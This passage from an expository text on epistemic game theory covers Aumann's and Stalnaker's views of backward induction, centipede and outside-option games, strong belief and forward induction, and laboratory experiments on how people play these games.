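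Bob's plan to stop fails Aumann's test because at state 1 he knows that Ann would go on at the third move, so going on would earn him 3 and stopping only 1. Stalnaker instead considers what Bob would think if play actually reached him. Bob would have seen Ann go on, so he could no longer believe that the state was 1. The nearest alternative is state 2, where play reaches him and everyone's plans from that point are the same as before. But at state 2 he thinks that the state may be 3, in which case Ann will stop at the third move and leave him with nothing. Since he can't be certain of gaining by going on, he can rationally stop and take 1.

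Ann's choices are also rational. She knows that Bob would stop, so she does better to take 2 at the first move than to go on and get 1. If play reached the third move, the nearest state would be 4, and she would go on. Both players are therefore rational at every node in Stalnaker's sense. At state 1 each player knows the state, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet Ann still stops at the first move.

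Bob's change of mind is plausible. At state 2, Ann goes on although she knows that Bob will stop, which costs her 1. Before the game, Bob was sure that she would go on at the third move. Her first move makes him doubt it, since he may reasonably wonder whether someone who has made one mistake will make another. He could also have concluded, more charitably, that she went on because she was aiming for the 3, and the next game depends on inferences of that sort. The definition of rationality does not require him to prefer either explanation.

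### What "if play reached Bob" means

Aumann and Stalnaker had each proved what they claimed. To compare the results, Halpern added one device to Aumann's model, a selection function, which takes a state and a node and returns the nearest state in which play reaches that node. It has to meet three conditions that Stalnaker had proposed:

- In the state it returns, play does reach the node.
- If play reaches the node in the original state anyway, the function returns that state.
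- Everyone's strategy from the node onwards stays the same.

A player is rational in Stalnaker's sense if her choice at each of her nodes makes sense given what she would know in the state that the function returns for that node. Aumann uses the same test, but always applies it to what she knows at the actual state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference as a switch of quantifiers, since Aumann requires a single state of knowledge to justify her choices at all nodes, while for Stalnaker the state of knowledge that justifies her choice can be different for each node.

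Both writers therefore accept that Bob's plan to stop is bad given what he knows at the start, but reasonable given what he would come to think. They disagree about which judgment matters in deciding whether he is rational.

Halpern then added a fourth condition, under which common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense does imply backward induction. A player must already consider possible anything she would consider possible about the rest of the game on reaching a node. She may drop possibilities when play surprises her, but not add new ones. The proof is almost the same as Aumann's, because at each node the player is still certain that everyone will make the backward-induction move later on.

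In the counter-model, Bob violates the condition because at state 1 he rules out Ann stopping at the third move, but at state 2 he does not. Pacuit and Roy treat Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the fourth condition also holds in reverse, so that reaching a node neither adds to nor removes from what a player thinks may happen next.

For a player at a surprising node, Stalnaker's reading seems more natural, since people do reconsider their view of others who behave oddly. Aumann's is easier to defend as a claim about the players before the game begins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some later authors read it this way. Part of the difficulty is the word "knowledge". Stalnaker points out in a note that players who are certain only of what they know in the partition sense have no beliefs to revise, and compares them to Cartesian sceptics, who are sure only of necessary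 truths and their own states of mind. Ken Binmore, a long-standing critic of Aumann, reached a partial truce with him in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), arguing that Aumann's claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted.

### The centipede game

In the game above, the backward induction path passes through every node. In many games it stops early, and players must reason about nodes they expect never to reach. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) uses payoffs that give the following three-move version.

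| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

At the third move Ann would stop, because she prefers 4 to 3. Expecting this, Bob would stop at the second move, because he also prefers 4 to 3. Expecting that, Ann stops at the first move, because she prefers 2 to 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would earn more if the game reached Ann's second turn.

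Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued in the late 1980s that common knowledge of rationality undermines itself here. To conclude that Ann stops at once, we need to assume that both players are rational, that Bob knows Ann is rational, and that Ann knows both that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at the first move. If she goes on, he has to give up something he thought he knew. Pacuit and Roy suggest that he could conclude either that Ann made a mistake or that she has doubts about his rationality or about what he believes of her. In either case, rationality is no longer common knowledge at his node.

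*Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes the result in its abstract as an inconsistency in the theory of the game at some information set, and adds that backward induction doesn't need common knowledge of rationality. This fits the short, finite list of assumptions above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Reny later strengthened the point by arguing that rationality can be common knowledge throughout a game only when backward induction reaches every node. The objection does not apply to the game where nobody stops, because backward induction reaches every node there. Stalnaker's counter-model shows a problem for such games too.

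Once Bob has to give up one of his assumptions, his best move is no longer certain. If he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ann will go on again, he expects more than 4 from going on. If Ann thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he will go on for this reason, she expects more than 2 from going on at the start. Her first move may then be a calculated risk instead of a mistake, which makes it even harder for Bob to interpret. Binmore, who questioned backward induction in 1987, thought it was generally accepted by the mid-1990s that rational players need not follow their backward-induction strategies after someone has departed from them.

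### Aumann's second argument

Aumann considers the Bicchieri and Reny argument unsound, but he showed in a 1998 paper that he could avoid the issue in the centipede game. He replaced substantive rationality with material rationality, which requires a player to choose rationally only at nodes reached in play. If material rationality is common knowledge at the start, Ann still stops at the first move.

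The proof finds the last node that play could reach if everyone's material rationality were common knowledge. Suppose it is the third node. If play gets there, Bob must have gone on at the second node, knowing that Ann would stop next and leave him with 3. He could have had 4 by stopping, so he wasn't rational. Suppose instead that it is the second node. If play gets there, Ann must have gone on at the first node, knowing that Bob would stop and leave her with 1. She could have had 2 by stopping, so she wasn't rational either. Play must therefore end at the first node. The argument works for a centipede of any length and doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a node that play doesn't reach.

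The proof depends on what a player knows when she moves. Aumann shows this with an example in which Bob, before the game, considers two cases possible. In the first, Ann goes on and then stops at the third move. In the second, she stops at once, though she would have gone on at the third move. Bob plans to go on, which is a mistake in the first case but would be a good plan in the second, so at the start he doesn't know that it is a mistake. Once Ann has gone on, he can rule out the second case and should stop.

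If we judged Bob by what he knows at the start, he would count as rational, and play would get past the first two moves. Aumann therefore updates each player's partition with the information that play has reached that player's node. The tree helps here because it represents what a player learns during the game, which the state space alone does not.

The result does not carry over to the game where nobody should stop. If Ann knows that Bob would stop, she stops and is materially rational, and play never reaches the node where Bob would carry out his bad plan. How rational Bob would be at that node therefore matters a great deal in this game.

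### Certainty that can be mistaken

Aumann's second argument also requires knowledge in the strict sense, and he warns that belief with probability one is not enough. In 1997 Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out what happens under this weaker notion, when there is common certainty of rationality (also called common belief in rationality) at the start of the game but not necessarily at later nodes.

Ben-Porath found that the outcomes consistent with this assumption are those left after eliminating strategies in two steps. First we remove every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Then we keep removing strictly dominated strategies until no strictly dominated strategies remain.

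In the three-move centipede, the first part removes only Ann's plan to go on twice, since going on and then stopping is never worse and sometimes better. The second part removes nothing. Ann gets 2 if she stops at once and 1 or 4, depending on Bob, if she goes on and then stops, so neither plan is always better. Bob's two plans give him the same payoff if Ann stops at once, so neither is strictly dominated. Ann may therefore go on, and the game may reach her second turn.

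Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. When she goes on instead, his earlier certainty places no limits on what he believes next. He concludes that she always goes on, so he goes on himself in the hope of getting 6. Ann expected this reaction and went on in order to get 4, which she now takes. Both chose rationally given their beliefs, and at the start each was certain that the other would. Strict knowledge rules this out, because Bob could not have known that Ann would stop if she was going to go on.

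Ben-Porath also identified extra assumptions that lead to more familiar predictions. The outcome is that of a Nash equilibrium if it is commonly certain that every player gives positive probability to the others' true strategies and beliefs, and also commonly certain which possibilities each player allows for. In the centipede game, Ann then stops at once. If it is commonly certain that anyone may slip at any node with a small probability, the players choose their backward-induction strategies. Bob can then attribute a surprising move to a slip, which gives him no reason to expect another.

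### Rationality from now on

Other theorists keep backward induction by limiting what players may conclude from an unexpected move. Andrés Perea's condition is common belief in future rationality. At every node, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from there on, believes that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. The players can believe anything about the past. When play in the centipede game reaches Bob, he may think that Ann has just blundered, but he must still expect her to take 4 over 3 at her next turn, so he stops.

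This condition rules out Stalnaker's state 1. If play reached Bob there, he would doubt Ann's future rationality, because he would think it possible that she was about to choose 0 over 3. The condition also avoids the inconsistency that Bicchieri and Reny found, since nobody has to explain how play reached the current node. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, had already found within Aumann's framework that backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later nodes, but does not require this knowledge about earlier ones.

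Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper reached a related condition in "Keep 'Hoping' for Rationality" (2009). They treat each move as a public announcement that play has reached a certain node, after which everyone updates their beliefs. They define rationality only over the choices still open to a player, so a player who has just chosen badly can count as rational again at the next node. Backward induction follows if the players are rational and it is common knowledge that their belief in one another's rationality will survive whatever happens in the game. The players do not need to know anything in advance about how the game will go, the part of Aumann's assumption that Stalnaker had objected to.

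The weakness of all these conditions is that they require players to ignore evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this attitude as acceptable after a single deviation, but less so when deviations are frequent or systematic. In a centipede game of a hundred moves, Ann might have continued forty times, and Bob would still have to be certain that she will stop at her next opportunity. Under a different rule for revising beliefs, called strong belief, players explain past moves as rational for as long as they can. This rule also leads to the backward-induction outcome.

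Bonanno, in *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals*, uses none of these rules for revising beliefs. His states describe only what actually happens, with no plans for nodes that play does not reach, and he pairs each state with a moment in time. The player moving at that moment has beliefs about what will happen after each action open to her. She has no belief about which action she will take, because she is still deliberating. She is rational if the action she then takes is the best one given those beliefs.

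Backward induction then follows from a chain of beliefs that starts with the first mover. She is rational and her beliefs are correct, she believes the same of the next player to move, she believes that this player believes the same of the one after, and so on. In the centipede, Ann's belief that Bob will stop if she goes on is a present belief about the future. She doesn't need a theory of how Bob would interpret her surprising move, because the model describes his beliefs only in states where he actually gets to move. The drawback is that the model can represent Stalnaker's point only through what Ann expects of Bob, not as a disagreement about Bob's disposition.

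### Centipede experiments

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 1992) reports the first laboratory test of the game. Two players faced piles of 40 and 10 cents. The first player could take the larger pile and leave the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubled both piles and gave the other player the same choice. The shortest version had four moves. Subjects played nine or ten games, each against a new opponent.

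| How the four-move game ended | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff | Share of 281 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Took at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| Took at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Took at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody took | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

Across all versions, including one with six moves and one with higher stakes, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move, where backward induction predicts every game will end.

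Most of the first movers who passed made a good choice, given how others played. About 38 per cent of second movers took the pile on their first turn, so a first mover who passed once and planned to take at move 3 would have averaged about $1.06, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. A first mover who correctly predicted this behaviour would have passed, so early passes are not evidence that people are irrational.

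At the last move, beliefs about the other player don't matter. About a quarter of the second movers who reached it passed, earning $1.60 instead of $3.20. They must have been generous, careless or confused. McKelvey and Palfrey explain the data by supposing that about 5 per cent of people are altruists who always pass. If everyone knows this, selfish players also have a reason to pass early on, because their opponents may take them for altruists and pass in turn. On this account, the subjects are reasoning well in a game of incomplete information, which differs slightly from the tree in the table.

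In *Field Centipedes*, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) recruited chess players at tournaments because they have a reputation for thinking ahead. When these players played the centipede game, 69 per cent of first movers, including every grandmaster, stopped at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij then brought chess players and students into the laboratory and varied who played whom.

| First mover | Second mover | Games that ended at the first move |
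|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 3% |
| Student | Chess player | 30% |
| Chess player | Student | 38% |
| Chess player | Chess player | 73% |

The two rows with students as first movers bear most directly on beliefs. The tree and the money were the same in both, and the students had no special skill in either. They stopped ten times as often when they faced a chess player, presumably because they expected the chess player to take the money at the next move. Chess players stopped about half as often against students as against each other. Kneeland used the same method in her ring games, but changed the opponent's payoffs instead of the opponent's identity.

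Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) got a very different result in *Checkmate*, where their own sample of strong chess players almost never stopped at the first move. They also had the players compete in a race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who leaves the total at 90 can force a win, and so can one who leaves it at 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Finding this winning plan requires backward induction but no beliefs about the opponent, because the plan works against anyone.

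Many of the chess players solved the race, but how well they did was not systematically related to how they played the centipede. This suggests that the ability to reason backwards does not decide behaviour in the centipede. The two chess studies also conflict, which makes it hard to treat 69 per cent, or any other figure, as the rate for people who think ahead.

Bernardo García-Pola, Nagore Iriberri and Jaromír Kovářík (2020), in *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, tried to separate the possible explanations by having subjects play many centipedes with payoffs for which competing theories gave different predictions. No single theory accounted for everyone. Most of the choices that departed from equilibrium fitted one of two models. In the first, people reason a limited number of steps ahead. In the second, they make mistakes, the costlier ones less often, and expect others to make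 mistakes too. Altruism and other unusual preferences explained very little, which counts against McKelvey and Palfrey's account.

When subjects play a centipede move by move, the experimenter sees only the path the game takes. If the game ends at once, the experimenter learns nothing about what the second mover would have done, or what he would have thought of a first mover who continued, which is what Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about. The centipede is also a poor test of their disagreement, because Aumann's second argument shows that the first mover stops without assuming anything about unreached nodes. The game in which both players do best if nobody stops would be more useful. An experimenter could ask the second mover for his choice and his expectations before the game and again after he sees the first mover continue, and check whether his confidence in her final move falls, as it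 does in Stalnaker's model.

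## An outside option refused: beliefs after a surprising move

When Ann continues in the centipede game, Bob has to interpret a move he did not expect. In the next game, his interpretation of such a move determines how he plays.

Ann can stay at home, which ends the game and gives both players 2. If she goes out, she and Bob each choose a concert, Chopin or Mozart, without seeing the other's choice. Both want to attend the same concert, but Ann prefers Chopin and Bob prefers Mozart. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, use the concert story for this kind of game, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, analyse it with the payoffs below.

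| | Bob picks Chopin | Bob picks Mozart |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays at home | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann goes out and picks Chopin | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes out and picks Mozart | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Theorists call the choice of concerts a battle of the sexes, and staying at home Ann's outside option.

If Ann goes out and picks Mozart, she gets at most 1, so she would do better at home whatever she believes about Bob. Going out and picking Chopin can make sense, because it gives her more than 2 on average if she thinks Bob is more than two-thirds likely to pick Chopin. So if Ann goes out and Bob still thinks she is rational, he has to conclude that she picked Chopin. He then picks Chopin too, because that gives him 1 instead of 0. In this kind of reasoning, called forward induction, a player treats an opponent's past move as a deliberate choice and infers from it what she plans to do next.

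Bob's information set contains two nodes, one for each concert Ann may have picked. It would still contain two nodes, with the same actions and payoffs, if Ann had no outside option and the game began with the concerts. Only the earlier part of the tree shows that she gave up a payoff of 2. Bob's choice depends on the probability *p* he gives to Ann having picked Chopin. He expects a payoff of *p* from Chopin and 3(1 − *p*) from Mozart, so he should pick Chopin only if *p* is at least 3/4.

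### An equilibrium in which Ann stays at home

A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and could be played as a separate game. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. Here the choice of concert is a subgame with three equilibria: both players pick Chopin, both pick Mozart, or both randomise. Randomising gives Ann an average payoff of 3/4. If the players expect the Mozart equilibrium or the randomised one, Ann does best to stay at home.

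Suppose they expect Mozart. Bob then plans to pick Mozart if Ann goes out, because he believes she would pick it too. He therefore believes that if she gave up 2, it would be for a concert worth at most 1 to her. The equilibrium conditions allow this belief because Ann never goes out, so the belief is never tested. Sequential equilibrium also allows it, because Bob can treat her going out as a slip unrelated to which concert she prefers.

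### Beliefs for every point in the game

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Hierarchies of Conditional Beliefs and Interactive Epistemology in Dynamic Games*, argue that a model should cover a player's beliefs at every point in the game, just as her strategy covers her moves. They use a conditional probability system, an idea they credit to Alfréd Rényi. It gives a probability P(A|B) to every claim A for each thing B that the player might observe, and it must meet three conditions:

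- P(B|B) = 1, so a player who observes something is certain of it.
- For each B, the numbers P(A|B) are ordinary probabilities.
- If A is part of B and B is part of C, then P(A|B) × P(B|C) = P(A|C).

The third condition is the usual rule for updating. Suppose that at the start Bob gives probability 0.08 to Ann going out for Chopin and 0.02 to her going out for Mozart. If she goes out, the condition requires him to give Chopin a probability of 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. But if he was certain at the start that she would stay at home, the condition reduces to some number times zero equals zero, which allows any belief about the concert. A conditional probability system requires Bob to have a belief after the surprise, but it does not determine which one.

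Each type of Bob can have such a conditional probability system over Ann's strategies and types, which specifies what he would think of her, and of her beliefs about him, after every possible move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi also built a universal type space for this setting, containing every coherent hierarchy of conditional beliefs. They require players to remain certain of each other's coherence after every observation. No observation can contradict this certainty, because players observe only moves, and no move can reveal that someone's beliefs are incoherent.

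A player is rational if her strategy is a sequential best reply to her conditional probability system. This means that, at every point her strategy allows the game to reach, no other strategy that also allows that point has a higher expected payoff given her beliefs there. Unlike Aumann's substantive rationality, this definition does not cover points that her strategy rules out. If Ann stays at home because she expects Bob to pick Mozart, she is rational whichever concert her strategy names for the case where she goes out.

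Four types from Battigalli and Siniscalchi's example, with names added here, show what remains open.

| Type | Belief at the start | Belief if Ann goes out | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Ann | Wary Bob will pick Mozart | The same | Stay at home |
| Hopeful Ann | Trusting Bob will pick Chopin | The same | Go out for Chopin |
| Wary Bob | Pessimistic Ann will stay at home | Pessimistic Ann is going to pick Mozart | Mozart |
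| Trusting Bob | Hopeful Ann will go out for Chopin | The same | Chopin |

If Pessimistic Ann meets Wary Bob, she stays at home. Both are rational, and there is common belief in rationality at the start of the game, so these assumptions allow this outcome. If she went out, Wary Bob would decide that she was irrational, although he could have concluded that she was Hopeful Ann.

### Strong belief

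Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) rule out Wary Bob with a condition on how players revise their beliefs. A player strongly believes a claim if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain unless the moves contradict it. Robert Stalnaker independently proposed nearly the same idea.

Ann can be rational and go out, because Hopeful Ann would do it. So if Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he must remain certain of it after she goes out, which leaves only Chopin.

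Being certain of two claims separately is normally the same as being certain of both together, but strong belief doesn't follow this rule. Consider the claims "Ann is rational" and "Ann expects Bob to pick Mozart". Each is compatible with her going out, but together they imply that she stays at home. Bob can't strongly believe both claims separately, because if she went out he would have to be certain of both, and they can't both be true in that case. But he can strongly believe the combined claim, as Wary Bob does, and drop it as soon as she goes out.

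### Three rounds of reasoning

The full argument needs three rounds.

| Assumption | Strategies left for Ann | Strategies left for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both are rational | Stay at home, or go out for Chopin | Chopin or Mozart |
| Each also strongly believes that the other is rational | Stay at home, or go out for Chopin | Chopin |
| Each also strongly believes that the other meets both conditions above | Go out for Chopin | Chopin |

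In the third round, Ann is certain that Bob will pick Chopin, so she goes out and gets 3 instead of 2. Bob gets 1, less than if she had stayed at home.

David Pearce and Pierpaolo Battigalli had already studied the general procedure, called extensive-form rationalizability. In each round, a strategy survives if it is a sequential best reply to some conditional probability system that gives the other players' surviving strategies a total probability of one at every point they can reach. If none of them can reach a point, the system must instead give probability one there to the survivors of the latest earlier round that can. Battigalli calls this the best-rationalization principle, because players always credit an opponent with the highest degree of sophistication that fits her moves so far.

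Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that this procedure yields exactly the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality, provided the type space contains every possible hierarchy of conditional beliefs. These strategies are called extensive-form rationalizable. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality means that players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational and also strongly believe in their opponents' rationality, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that the theorem is meant to show what the procedure assumes, so that people can judge whether those assumptions are plausible in a given case, and that it is not an unqualified defence of the procedure.

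### Why this gives the backward-induction outcome

In games where players see every move and nobody is indifferent between two endings, common strong belief in rationality leads to the same outcome as backward induction. In the three-move centipede from the previous section, a rational Ann would never go on twice, because at the third move she prefers 4 to 3. She might go on once and then stop, if she expects Bob to go on. So if she goes on, Bob can still think she is rational, and he must then expect her to stop at her next turn. He prefers to stop first and take his 4. Ann can predict this, so she stops at once.

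Bob reaches the backward-induction choice here, but in other games he may not. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use an example from Philip Reny.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the fourth move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at the fourth move, so Ann would stop at the third, Bob at the second, and Ann at the first. Suppose instead that Ann goes on at the first move. She has given up a payoff of 3, and the only better payoff left is the 4 she gets if nobody stops. A rational Bob would never go on at the fourth move, so Bob can no longer believe both that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational. He keeps the first belief and drops the second, so he concludes that she is hoping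 for the 4 and will go on again at the third move. He therefore goes on at the second move and plans to stop at the fourth, where he gets 3.

If Ann goes on against that plan, she gets at most 2, so she takes the 3 at the first move, as she does under backward induction. The two ways of reasoning predict the same outcome but different responses from Bob if Ann surprises him by going on. The general theorem also guarantees only that the outcomes match.

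### When the players rule out some beliefs in advance

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's main theorem requires a type space that contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs. They show why by removing the types Hopeful Ann and Trusting Bob from their example. No rational Ann in the smaller space goes out, so if Ann does go out, she contradicts her rationality, and strong belief in it no longer restricts what Bob thinks afterwards. He may expect her to choose Mozart, and Ann stays at home even with common strong belief in rationality.

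Battigalli and Friedenberg (2009), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, argue that real situations can be like this. In a society where everyone drives on the right and takes it for granted that everyone knows this, if Ann sees Bob driving on the left, she can't explain it by supposing that he expects her to be on the left too. She has to think he is being irrational.

They apply the same idea to the outside-option game, but give the option to Bob and assume a "lady's choice" convention, in which everyone takes for granted that Ann will go for her favourite ending if she gets to move. With the roles used here, the convention would favour Bob, and everyone would expect him to pick Mozart. A rational Ann who expects this stays at home. If she goes out anyway, Bob can't suppose she was hoping for Chopin, because he is certain that she expected Mozart. He has to conclude that she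 is irrational, and he may then think she has picked Mozart, so he follows the convention.

Battigalli and Friedenberg also work out which predictions are possible if we don't know what the players take for granted. The answer is what they call an extensive-form best response set, which consists of a set of strategies for each player. Each strategy in it must be a sequential best reply to some conditional probability system that strongly believes in the other player's set, and any other sequential best reply to the same system must also be included. They prove that common strong belief in rationality always produces a set of this kind, and that every such set arises in some type space. In the concert game there are three:

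- Ann goes out for Chopin, and Bob picks Chopin.
- Ann stays at home, and Bob would pick Mozart.
- Ann stays at home, and Bob might pick either.

This limits how much forward induction can establish, since two people who know each other well may share assumptions that the universal type space does not impose. But the convention argument also depends on a strong assumption, that after Ann goes out, Bob doubts her rationality before he doubts that she accepts the convention. If he thought she might not have heard of it, he could again explain her move as rational, and he would pick Chopin.

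### Purpose or slip

Even without a convention, Bob might think that Ann went out by mistake. Most models can't represent this, because a player's strategy in a state stands both for what she does and for what she intends to do. In Battigalli and De Vito's model, a player's plan consists of her beliefs about her own future moves, and her behaviour is a separate part of the state. She is rational if her plan is optimal given her other beliefs and she follows it.

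In Battigalli and De Vito's example, one type of Ann plans to stay at home, and to pick Mozart if she goes out anyway. One type of Bob is certain at the start that he is facing this type. If she does go out, he still thinks she has this plan and failed once to carry it out. He expects her to follow the rest of it, so he picks Mozart. Battigalli and De Vito call this expectation "belief in continuation consistency". Bob no longer believes that she is rational, since she didn't follow her plan, but he still believes that she planned well.

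They prove that in games with visible moves and no relevant ties, backward induction follows if players are rational and there is common belief, at every point in the game, that everyone plans optimally and has this expectation. Players can keep these beliefs after any surprising move, because a move can show that someone departed from a plan but not that the plan was bad. This makes precise Perea's informal idea that players may treat unexpected moves as mistakes. Under forward induction, Bob instead changes his view of Ann's plan and keeps believing that she follows it.

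The separation also requires an assumption about Ann's beliefs. Suppose she starts out believing that Bob will pick Chopin with probability 0.8, but would lower this to 0.2 if she went out, even though she would have learned nothing new about him. Before she moves, going out and picking Chopin has an expected payoff of 2.4. However, she foresees that once she is out she would expect only 0.6 from Chopin and 0.8 from Mozart, and would pick Mozart. She therefore stays at home, though she would like to commit to Chopin. Battigalli and De Vito exclude such cases by requiring that a player's own moves do not change her beliefs about others. The conditions on a conditional probability system do not guarantee this, because they allow a player who was certain she would stay at home to revise her beliefs in any way if she finds herself outside.

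It seems reasonable for Bob to suspect that Ann's move was a slip if going out only took pressing the wrong button, and that she had a purpose if she had to buy a ticket first. Her payoffs are the same in both cases, so he can't tell from the tree which reading to choose.

### Outside-option experiments

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) ran an early test with this kind of game in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*. The outside option changed how people played, but the researchers found "only limited support" for forward induction. They think part of the effect came from offering the option to only one player, which drew attention to the outcome that player prefers.

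Forward induction applies only if the outside option is worth more than one of the concerts. If staying at home gave Ann a payoff of only 0.5, she might go out for either concert, and Bob would learn nothing from her going out. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, report that uninformative options like this affected play in the same way as informative ones. Shahriar (2011), in *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point*, notes that the effect appears even when the option is worth less than either of the matching outcomes. Second movers who gave way in these experiments may therefore have been responding to the first mover's special position and not to what she gave up. Shahriar (2014), in *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction*, attributes the limited support found in earlier experiments to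 confusion between these two effects, and examines how forward induction interacts with unequal payoffs and with asymmetries that arise in a game that starts out fully symmetric.

*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) gives the most detailed figures, from a game where forward induction competes with an obvious fair split. Balkenborg and Nagel ran 13 sessions with 154 students in Bonn in 1989 and 1990. Two players could agree on 9 points for the first and 3 for the second, or on 6 each, and got nothing if their choices differed. In about half of the games, the first player could instead take an outside option that paid her 7 and the other player 4. By forward induction, a first player who refuses 7 must be aiming for 9, so the second player should accept 3.

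| | No outside option | Outside option available |
|---|---|---|
| First player took the outside option | – | 88% of games |
| Game ended in the 9–3 split | 1% of games | Under 2% of games |
| First player chose 9–3, if the pair got to choose | 11% | 57% |
| Second player chose 9–3, if the pair got to choose | 4% | 18% |
| The two choices differed, if the pair got to choose | 14% | 49% |

Both players chose the 9–3 split more often after a refusal, but second players did so only 18 per cent of the time. At that rate, a first player who refused and aimed for 9 would average about 1.6 points, against a certain 7 from the outside option. She would have needed a 78 per cent chance of agreement to match it. The 88 per cent who took the outside option therefore chose sensibly, whether or not they understood forward induction. Only about 225 of the 1,883 games included a refusal, so the percentages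 in the last three rows of the right-hand column are less certain.

Balkenborg and Nagel suggest that fairness explains much of this. Forward induction assumes that the points are the players' real payoffs and that everyone knows it. But some second players would rather get nothing than accept 3 out of 12, and if more than two ninths of them feel this way, aiming for 9 earns less on average than taking the 7. Also, a first player who likes equality might refuse the 7 in order to reach the 6–6 split, so the second player can believe that the first is rational and still expect the equal split. On this account, forward induction fails here because the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, which is the kind of incomplete information that Harsanyi's types were designed to represent.

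In the last five rounds, subjects submitted complete strategies. Second players proposed the 9–3 split more often in sessions where first players had more often refused the outside option and aimed for 9 (rank correlation 0.63). This suggests that some second players had learned from earlier games what a refusal usually meant.

Brandts and colleagues tested forward induction with two firms that both want a market big enough for only one. First the incumbent and then its rival may pay half of the entry cost in advance, and then both decide at the same time whether to compete. By forward induction, a rival that prepays must intend to compete, because prepaying and then staying out is worse than never prepaying, so the incumbent should give way. But when 72 students played this game, the incumbent ended up alone in the market three times as often as the rival. Prepayments did affect later choices,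 but many players apparently thought that whoever moves first has the advantage. After reviewing the earlier experiments, Brandts and colleagues concluded that "the jury is still out".

Choices alone don't show how people reason, so *Forward induction* (Evdokimov and Rustichini, 2016) asked players of a battle of the sexes with an outside option to write detailed reports. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of forward induction, and the players who wrote them were more likely to act on it. First movers who understood the signal often doubted that the other player would, which is a good reason to take the outside option. The same kind of doubt appeared in the ring games.

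*Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* describes an experiment in which participants played against a computer that often departed from backward induction at the start. They knew that it was nevertheless choosing its best reply to some belief about what they would do, which rules out a slip as the explanation for its move. Overall, participants tended to respond as if the computer was after a larger prize than the one it had given up, which fits extensive-form rationalizability. But they could have responded the same way by ignoring the refused prize and considering only those still ahead.

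## A trust game with guilt: payoffs that depend on beliefs

In the outside-option game, Bob's beliefs about Ann's plan determined which concert he should pick, but his payoff at each ending didn't depend on anyone's beliefs. In the next game, his payoff at an ending depends on what Ann expected. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed this game to study why promises make people more trustworthy.

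Ann can stay out or go in. If she goes in, Bob decides whether to roll a die. If he rolls, Ann gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, in which case she gets nothing, so a roll gives her $10 on average.

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | $5 | $5 |
| Ann goes in and Bob doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
| Ann goes in and Bob rolls | $10 on average | $10 |

If both players care only about their own money, Bob doesn't roll. Ann foresees this and stays out, and they get $5 each when they could have had $10.

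### A payoff with a belief in it

Charness and Dufwenberg suppose that Bob feels guilty if he gives Ann less than he thinks she expected. Let *a* be the probability Ann assigns at the start to Bob rolling, so she expects 10*a* dollars from going in. Bob doesn't know *a* but estimates it as *b*. If he doesn't roll, Ann gets nothing, so he thinks he has let her down by 10*b*. Guilt lowers his payoff by *g* × 10*b*, where *g* measures how sensitive he is to guilt. Not rolling is therefore worth 14 − 10*gb* to him, and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if *gb* is above 0.4.

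Suppose *g* is 1. If Bob thinks Ann expected him to roll with probability 0.8, not rolling is worth 14 − 8, or 6, to him, and he rolls. If he thinks she expected it with probability 0.2, not rolling is worth 14 − 2, or 12, and he keeps the $14. In both cases the tree, the dollar payoffs and Bob's sensitivity to guilt are the same, and he knows which node he is at.

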